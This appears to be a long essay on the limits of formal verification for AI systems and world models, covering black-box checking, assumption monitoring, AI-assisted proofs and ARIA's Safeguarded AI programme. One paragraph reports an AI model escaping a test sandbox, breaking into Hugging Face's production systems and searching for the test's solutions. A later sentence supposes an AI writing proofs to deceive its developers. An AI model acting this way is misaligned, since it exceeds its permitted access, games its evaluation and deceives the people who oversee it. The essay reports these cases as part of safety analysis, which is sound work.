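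To support a proof that nobody can win a level within a given budget, a learned model only has to contain all of the real game's winning sequences that use the least budget. If the game had any win within the budget, these sequences would be within it too, so the model would contain a win that the proof had ruled out. Similarly, a model can support a safety proof if it contains at least one accident whenever the real world has any. But an engineer can't check this condition directly without knowing about the accidents that the proof is supposed to exclude.

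Pan and colleagues tested AWM on two modified levels in which a block has to reach an exit. They searched the game's own program exhaustively and found that winning takes at least 19 units on one level and 36 on the other, so they set the budgets to 18 and 35 to make both levels impossible. AWM played each level in three runs, and in all six runs it produced a valid Lean proof that the level was impossible under the rules AWM had learned.

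The verdict was right every time, but two of the proofs gave the wrong minimum cost: 20 instead of 19, and 47 instead of 36. In one run, AWM had not learned that the block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other, it had attributed a failed shot to limited range instead of terrain. With a budget of 19, the model that gave 20 would have led to a valid proof that the level could not be won, even though it can.

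The researchers searched the game's program and found a more efficient way to win. After they told AWM that one existed, it corrected both models within four further attempts. The researchers also used the program to show that five of the six proofs hold for the real game. Nobody has such a program for a street, so an accident may be the first sign that a model is missing a rule.

### Replaying counterexamples on the real system

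The second premise describes how refinement tools work today, but a tool could also replay a counterexample on the real system. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, proposed a method of this kind for systems whose internal structure is unknown:

1. L*, the learning algorithm from the section on compositional reasoning, experiments on the system and builds a small automaton that fits the results.
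2. A model checker looks for a violation in this automaton.
3. If there is one, the tool tries it on the system. If the system does the same, the error is real. Otherwise, L* uses the difference to improve the automaton.
4. If there is none, the tool tests whether the system behaves like the automaton. Any difference goes back to L*.

The loop resembles CEGAR, except that the system itself decides whether a counterexample is spurious.

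Black-box checking is an efficient way to find bugs. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested it on 77 models of real network protocols and industrial controllers. When the full model could be learned, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4 percent of the queries needed to learn it. On a set of difficult industrial benchmarks, it found 94 percent of the safety violations. One of these systems had 3,966 states, but learned models averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 properties.

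Proving that no bugs remain is harder than finding bugs. Pellen and colleagues write that being sure a learned model is correct requires strong and typically unrealistic assumptions. In most of their experiments, they stopped testing once the learned model was correct, which they could tell only because they already had the true model.

The method also needs a system that can fail safely. A tester can crash and restart a network server repeatedly, but can't replay a predicted collision with a pedestrian to check whether it is real. Even if the pedestrian stepped back in one trial, that would not show that other pedestrians will do the same.

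### The combination lock

Step 4 takes the most effort. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests is enough on its own. If the longest test has N inputs, the system may behave correctly for N inputs and incorrectly after that. The tester therefore must make assumptions about the system. Peled and colleagues assume that it has at most a known number of states, that the tester knows every possible input and can always reset the system, and that the same inputs always have the same effect.

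Even then, the number of tests can be enormous. Consider a lock that opens after n correct digits in a row and returns to its starting state after a wrong one. A learned model in which the lock never opens passes every test until someone enters the right code. To rule out the existence of a working code, a tester has to try all 10^n codes. A 12-digit lock has only 13 states, so a model checker with the wiring diagram would find the code almost immediately. Without the diagram, a tester who enters one digit per second may need more than 30,000 years.

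The same problem affects models that are nearly complete. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) measures a tester's uncertainty by the number of extra states e that the system may have beyond those in the model. For a model with s states and p possible inputs, a standard method needs on the order of

s² · p^(e+1)

tests. With 100 states, ten inputs and no extra states, this is about 10^5 tests. Five extra states raise it to 10^10. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a single additional on/off variable can have a much larger effect. If the modeller of a 100-state system overlooked one, there could be 100 extra states, and the formula gives 10^105 tests.

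They reduce the problem by replacing the limit on the number of hidden states with the assumption that a tester can reach every state by following a familiar scenario and then giving at most k more inputs. They prove that some existing test methods cover all such systems. With 100 familiar scenarios, ten inputs and k = 2, about 10^7 tests cover systems with up to 100 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 11,100 states. The tests can still miss a fault that is three inputs away from every familiar scenario.

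Few systems behave like combination locks. Peled and colleagues call these locks pathological, and show that in almost all randomly generated machines, a tester will find an existing error in polynomial time. However, some real hazards do resemble locks, such as a back door that opens with a password, or an accident that requires five separate faults in a particular order. Even for an ordinary machine, a tester needs exponentially many tests to be certain that there is no error.

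A street is harder to test than any of these machines because nobody can reset it, nobody has a complete list of its inputs, and people do not react the same way each time.

### Is there really no concrete model?

Krentsel and colleagues defend something close to the third premise. They argue that, in general, nobody can certify that a model of an open, changing world includes everything relevant. Reasoning inside the model cannot reveal what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model raises the same question. Engineers can test directly in the world, but many dangerous conditions are too rare, expensive or risky to try.

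Even an environment that people built can turn out to be open. In July 2026, an OpenAI model took a cybersecurity test in what its evaluators thought was an isolated sandbox. As Krentsel and colleagues recount, the model exploited an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, reached the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. A proof that the model could not escape might have been valid for the sandbox as designed, because the design did not include the flaw.

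An environment is not open if people can fix its rules completely. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes environments whose developers state the dynamics as symbolic rules and write a program that reproduces them exactly. The same program can then serve as both the environment and the agent's model, so predicting many steps ahead adds no error. Any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception. For example, a warehouse program may move a pallet exactly as specified, but the camera may have mistaken a crouching worker for a pallet.

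### Allowing for more than anyone has seen

One way to deal with unknown behaviour is to make the model deliberately permissive, so that it covers more than anyone expects to happen. This can work surprisingly well when the property is simple. Suppose a robot can see 5 metres in every direction and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The engineer assumes only that nothing else on the floor moves faster than 2 metres per second. At speed v, the robot needs v seconds and v²/2 metres to stop, and in that time an object can come 2v metres closer. The robot can therefore always stop before contact if

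v²/2 + 2v ≤ 5,

which allows speeds up to 1.7 metres per second.

This proof covers workers, carts and machines that nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on what the objects are. It guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time anything touches it. The guarantee fails if the sensors miss a glass door, or if a person steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre away. If, as a precaution, the engineer removes the assumed limit on how fast other objects can move, no robot speed above zero is provably safe.

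*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the same problem for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model should contain. If engineers know the variables but let them vary too freely, the verifier is likely to report so many spurious bugs that it becomes useless.

A probabilistic model can represent the unknown as one extra state, "something else happened", which counts as a failure. The engineer then needs an upper bound on the probability of entering this state. After 1,000 days without a surprise, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the probability is below about 0.3 percent per day, which gives a bound of about two thirds over a year. Even this weak bound assumes that the coming year will resemble the past 1,000 days, and an open world does not ensure that.

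### Monitoring the assumptions

An engineer can also accept that the model may be wrong and have the system check its assumptions while it runs. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for every important assumption that a system can observe, with a planned response to each alarm, such as falling back to an older version. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a vehicle must both detect that visibility has dropped below the level for which its developers validated it and work out what that means for driving safely.

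AWM's learned rules made good monitors in one test. Pan and colleagues changed a hidden pattern in a game so that each click altered 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the rules from the original game rejected all 4,031 of the resulting transitions. However, they could reject a transition only after the click. This does no harm in a game, but in the warehouse the alarm "the cart has left cell 5" may go off at the same tick as the collision.

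A monitor is most useful when conditions deteriorate slowly. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 87.5 metres to stop. If fog thickens gradually, an alarm that sounds when visibility falls to 90 metres is early enough. If the car drives into a fog bank with 40 metres' visibility, a stopped lorry may already be too close for the car to stop in time.

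The system also needs something safe to do after the alarm. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Engineers also can't write an alarm for a variable nobody has thought of. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors built from the same model can inherit its omissions, and they recommend adding independent measurements.

### Recalibrating the model as data arrive

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange proposes updating the abstraction and its error estimates continuously. The example is a delivery robot that has learned to use a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracks the model's error at each location would mark the route as uncertified.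 It could also shorten the robot's planning horizon where the model is less reliable, or send the robot to collect more data.

Delgrange presents this as a research agenda rather than a result. Current estimates of the abstraction error often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored everything. One building block, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of all the models plausible given the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. It needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general environments. Recent work has extended the theory to deep learning, but not yet to practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

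Data also arrive most slowly on rarely used routes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk on the shortcut is below 0.1 percent per trip, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without an accident. At one trip a day, this takes about eight years, and the forklifts' timetable will probably have changed by then. If the robot avoids the shortcut until someone certifies the route, it stays safe but collects no data on the forklifts.

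I think a change in a familiar place is a worse problem. The robot has plenty of data on the main corridor, so its estimated error there is small. If forklifts start using the corridor, the estimate will stay small until the robot meets one.

Repairs are easier when the model consists of explicit rules, because the search for an error can start from a list of the rules that a proof relied on. A neural world model has no such list. Pan and colleagues planted a false rule in a correct model of one level and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find a move whose outcome the faulty model predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without the list, 29 with it, and 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false.

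Corrections may also affect many systems at once. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* points out that an error in a shared world model can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. It concludes that anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned environment must first establish that the environment is valid for its intended use. If the model is continuously recalibrated, the deployer would also have to recheck each certificate that depended on a corrected part.

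### The dispute over physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson criticised the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that the best anyone could expect for the physical world is a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

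According to Dickson, the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. A proof that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Even with a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer could not easily tell whether their machine matched the one in the proof.

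Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even if a verifier proves an AI system safe relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. In his words, "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why. He considers formal verification a valuable part of a broader portfolio, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

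Defenders replied that the critics were attacking a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe for humans. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a simple gatekeeper would provably prevent the synthesis machine from making any others. An AI system of any complexity could propose designs, as long as it supplied a proof that the gatekeeper could check.

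Omohundro argued that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Chip designers already follow rules that make their circuits behave predictably. He also argued that the sceptics' argument is a reason to seek proofs, since a complex system without a proof of safety probably has weaknesses, and powerful AI systems will find them.

I think Omohundro is right about the gatekeeper. It closes the part of the environment that matters for its property, much as the interlock did in the warehouse. Hatfield-Dodds is also right that this moves the problem, here to the biosafety board. But the move helps, because experts can study a fixed list before anyone uses the machine, whereas nobody can study every sequence an AI system might propose. Useful new sequences do have to wait for approval, and, as Dickson pointed out, somebody has to keep checking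 that the real machine still matches its design.

Omohundro's appeal to physics is less convincing. He noted that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces at work in everyday life, and that engineers have built reliable models on it. But the forklift in the shortcut obeyed the known laws of physics, and the robot's model was still wrong because it did not include a forklift.

The gatekeeper approach also becomes much harder when the property concerns effects outside the system being checked. Another participant in the debate gave the example of a program that sends a series of apparently harmless requests and triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To prove that this never happens, a verifier would need a model of every server the program might contact. A gatekeeper can enforce a speed limit on a care robot without a model of the patient, but it needs one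 to determine whether the robot's advice will harm the patient.

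## Can AI assistance extend these methods within a few years?

A gatekeeper that accepts only designs with proofs is of little use if each proof takes years to write. Proofs about real software took that long until recently, but since 2025 language models have greatly reduced the time needed. Anyone who wants a guarantee about an AI system must also write a formal model of its environment and show that the model fits the world. AI has helped less with writing the model, and hardly at all with showing that it fits.

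### Proposing invariants

Refinement and IC3 stall when they cannot find a suitable statement, such as "an even number of switches is on". A language model can sometimes guess one from the design's source code, which shows what the designer intended.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to rIC3, the model checker that solved the most bit-level safety problems in the 2025 hardware competition. Its example is a circuit that adds three 16-bit numbers a, b and c in two ways. In one clock cycle, the circuit stores a + b and c in one pair of registers, and a + c and b in another. In the next cycle, it adds up each pair. The two totals should always be equal, but this property is not inductive, because the totals can agree in one cycle while the pairs have different sums, which makes the totals differ in the next. The missing invariant is that the two pairs have equal sums.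 A person can see this at once, but IC3 has to build it out of single bits, which takes on the order of 2^16 (about 65,000) clauses because of the carries.

The tool looks for such invariants in a loop:

1. It finds a state that satisfies the property but has a successor that violates it, and passes this state to the language model.
2. The language model proposes an extra statement that should exclude the state.
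3. Bounded model checking looks for a run that violates the new statement. If there is one, the language model has to revise its proposal.
4. The tool checks that the statement really excludes the state from step 1.
5. The tool checks whether everything is now inductive, and gives IC3 a fixed time to fill in missing details. If this fails, the loop starts again with a new state.

Su and colleagues used it to prove that two small processor cores comply with RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Earlier model checkers had not completed this proof. The researchers replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations from a standard test framework, so the proof does not show that the cores multiply or divide correctly.

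Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, tested how much such a loop matters. One of their examples is a protocol by which several computers decide together whether to carry out a transaction. They first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant, had a model checker test it, and returned any counterexample. Claude failed 44 times before time ran out. Each proposal had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but false ones kept appearing. Claude often assumed, for example, that the protocol aborts only if some computer has not voted yes, when it can also abort if every computer votes yes and one then crashes. A counterexample to the whole invariant does not show which clause is wrong, so Claude alternated between similar versions.

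Their own tool, IC3Syn, uses IC3 to pick one bad state at a time. The language model only has to suggest clauses that exclude this state, and the tool checks each clause separately. On the same protocol, this took 171 seconds and two requests to the language model. IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, including an industrial one on which four older tools had failed. Each search covered only a small, fixed number of computers, but Cao and colleagues then proved that the invariants hold for any number.

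A wrong suggestion in either tool wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the checker tests the final invariant.

### Proposing abstractions

An abstraction can lead to a false proof if nobody checks that it is sound. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to simplify 35 planning problems, and ran each one five times. In one of them, a robot goes to a restaurant, collects an order, goes to the client's home and hands the order over. The simplified version should have two actions, "pick up" and "deliver". Experts scored how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o made correctly:

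| Task | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a detail, such as the view from a hotel room | 10 | 99.7% |
| Merge alternatives, such as booking a hotel or an Airbnb | 8 | 97% |
| Merge a sequence of steps | 11 | 80% |
| Merge several alternative sequences | 6 | 61% |

Newer models would probably score higher. A bigger problem is that the experts only compared the results with a reference solution and did not check soundness. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that a model checker could check soundness if given a mapping from each abstract action to the concrete steps it stands for. They did not ask GPT-4o for this mapping and left it for future work.

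### Proofs about real software

Verified software is usually compared with seL4, an operating system kernel. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that, at an early stage of AI assistance, Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

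Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has since proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically turned the existing OSS-Fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

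Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed and wrote fixes for them.

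The comparison with seL4 is somewhat unfair because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. An image library could pass even if it decoded every photograph as a black square. Exceptions include a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard.

A closer match is xv6, a Unix-like kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). It has 6,657 lines of code and runs on eight processor cores at once, and interrupts and power failures can happen at any moment. The project took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework. If only the two authors worked on it, that is at most seven months of one person's time. One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types "echo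 hello world", the system can then print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did much of the thinking. They designed the framework and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4, but a proof checker checks it, so nobody has to read it. The theorem is a safety property, however, so it would also hold for a kernel that never printed anything. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond.

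Very long proofs also need organisation. Mathematicians expected a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's agents finished one in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the theorem statements and their dependencies, which they used to choose what to prove next. Much depended on how the problem was divided, as it does in compositional reasoning.

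### Writing the model

AI can also write formal models quickly when the rules already exist in another form. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review the Miden virtual machine, a simulated computer for cryptographic applications. Over six months, AI agents built several analysis tools and a formal model of how the machine executes programs, and the work produced 95 checked proofs about the machine's core library. The tools also uncovered a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

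People still have to check that the formal model matches what they intend. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, describes formalising a result in cryptography and reports that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. Most of the staff's time went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them easily. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally, in *The proof is in the spec*, that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They discuss an engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a piece of Anthropic's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the software is now correct.

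Some environments are harder to model than others, even among computer chips. The proofs for the 123 libraries and for xv6 both use RISC-V, which has an official formal model. Most personal computers use the older x86 instruction set. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is notably harder to model. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 published their first complete proof about an x86 program in October 2026. Official models can also be wrong. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in the RISC-V model.

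Outside computing, there may be no written rules to translate. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded a team to model drug companies' supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. A language model could have turned their answers into equations in minutes, but it could not have supplied details such as which deliveries usually arrive late at a particular warehouse.

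### Why software suits AI, and how a world model differs

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models, because it does not matter if they make things up. The proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the AI agent can try again thousands of times without harming anyone. The program being verified also stays the same while the agent works, and its instruction set gives every byte a fixed meaning.

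A learned world model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, and they determine exactly what it predicts in every situation, so a statement about its predictions is as precise as one about a program.

Feedback is available but can be slow. IC3Syn finished its whole search on the transaction protocol in less than three minutes, while the grayscale braking benchmark took more than 1,000 GPU-hours. An agent that has to wait days to learn whether a controller is safe cannot improve by trying thousands of variants.

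The biggest difference is in how the model relates to the world. Chip makers design their processors to follow the instruction set, and can correct or discard a chip that does not. Developers of a world model have no such control over the pedestrians it describes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine the quality of formal evidence. For an AI system on a street, the world model also has to match the street.

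AI can help look for mismatches by suggesting forgotten variables, searching logs for events that the model rules out, and designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 often exposed the planted false rule in the game described earlier, but that test had a known error to find. An agent searching for omissions in a model of a street gets no signal when it has found them all.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

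ARIA's £59 million programme, which has been running since mid-2024, is a partial test of the timescale. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The planned uses were in cyber-physical systems, where software controls or plans physical processes such as balancing an energy grid. Ammann writes that the programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers.

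ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to build tools for modelling and proof, train specialised AI systems to use them, and apply the results. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the training part just before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities that the programme had planned to develop, so ARIA would more likely than not end up choosing no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

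ARIA later cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications, though first-phase projects continue. Ammann's programme page explains that the demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that companies might hold back high-risk AI that people could misuse, but rapid progress had proved that wrong. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme therefore turned to strengthening society's defences, starting with cybersecurity, where the need seemed most urgent.

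None of these reasons was a failure of verification. But the cancelled phase would have provided the best evidence on whether quantitative guarantees for physical systems are achievable by 2027, and there will now be much less evidence. The remaining work starts in a more favourable setting, because an American defence programme had already shown in the 2010s that systems with verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks by security experts, even on a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA asked for teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they can today, and for other teams to attack those systems.

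### Two long-term bets

The programme still has more ambitious goals for its tools, including a common language for models. Engineers currently describe a pump with differential equations, its control software as a transition system, and the demand for water with probabilities. ARIA's researchers want to express all of these in one framework, so that they can combine the models and the proofs about them. The framework should allow infinite state spaces and cover both known probabilities and cases like the warehouse cart, where nobody can assign any. Ammann compares the aim to the relational model of 1970, which underlies the database language SQL and much of modern data storage.

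If this works, a team could reuse a verified model of a pump instead of writing a new one, and AI agents could work on many parts at once. But a common language would not make the parts less dependent on each other, so a model that includes ten pedestrians who react to each other would still be hard to divide.

The other approach relies on neural certificates. The programme thesis concedes that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. Instead, AI would train a certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. The thesis assumes that checking a certificate takes far less effort than finding one. This is true of circuit invariants, but neural barrier functions usually take longer to check than to find. Better AI could still help by finding certificates that are easier to check because they have wider margins or simpler formulas. The approach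 will work only if such certificates exist for systems as complicated as a power grid.

### Forecasts and the pace of AI

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. The projects on the 123 libraries and xv6 followed within a year, which suggests that he was right about the direction, although most software still has no proof. Dalrymple expected general models to soon make specialised ones unnecessary, and he has also been largely right, at least for proofs about code.

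Ammann is more cautious about other fields. The programme thesis from May 2026 leaves open how fast AI-assisted verification can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and what its limits will be in 2027. ARIA plans to revise its goals regularly because AI is advancing at "substantial but uncertain rates". None of these forecasts gives a date for useful guarantees in open environments.

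METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the general pace of AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, counted in a skilled person's working hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that on largely software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, they will reach about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, by the end of 2027, when ARIA's programme ends.

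Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, or about 40,000 working hours. If METR's trend continues, models will not be able to complete tasks of this length until about the start of 2030. Yet in 2026, AI agents verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days, with two researchers planning the work. A proof breaks down into thousands of small steps, and the proof checker catches each mistake before the next step builds on it. Software verification can therefore advance faster than the trend for single tasks. Work without such a checker, including most environment modelling, may well lag behind.

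### What more proof search cannot remove

If AI made verification a million times faster, a tool that divides each dimension into 100 cells could handle three more dimensions in the same time. In the earlier example of a motionless object, even the best possible division of the space would allow only about 11 more dimensions. AI helps far more when it finds a statement like "x is even", which makes the cells unnecessary. Some combinations of system and property may have no such statement, and for those, faster search brings only these modest gains.

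People also have to decide what to prove. ARIA's thesis points out that a specification contains choices about acceptable risk, and that the people affected may disagree about them. An AI system can explain the options or find a compromise, but a proof cannot show whether a risk of one death per billion kilometres is acceptable.

AI-written models also need more trust than AI-written proofs. A checker will reject a false proof even if an AI system wrote it to deceive its developers, but it will accept a valid proof about a model that leaves out a hazard. Ammann lists the reliability and alignment of AI agents among the programme's open questions because how much the agents can contribute depends on how far people can rely on them. Developers who use AI to model another AI system's environment need an independent way to check the model, such as separate teams or fresh measurements.

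Finally, real-world measurements take time. A fleet of 1,000 cars could collect the 16 months of driving data from the earlier sampling example in 12 hours. But the data would cover only one day's weather and traffic, and pedestrians would not yet have learned how the new cars behave.
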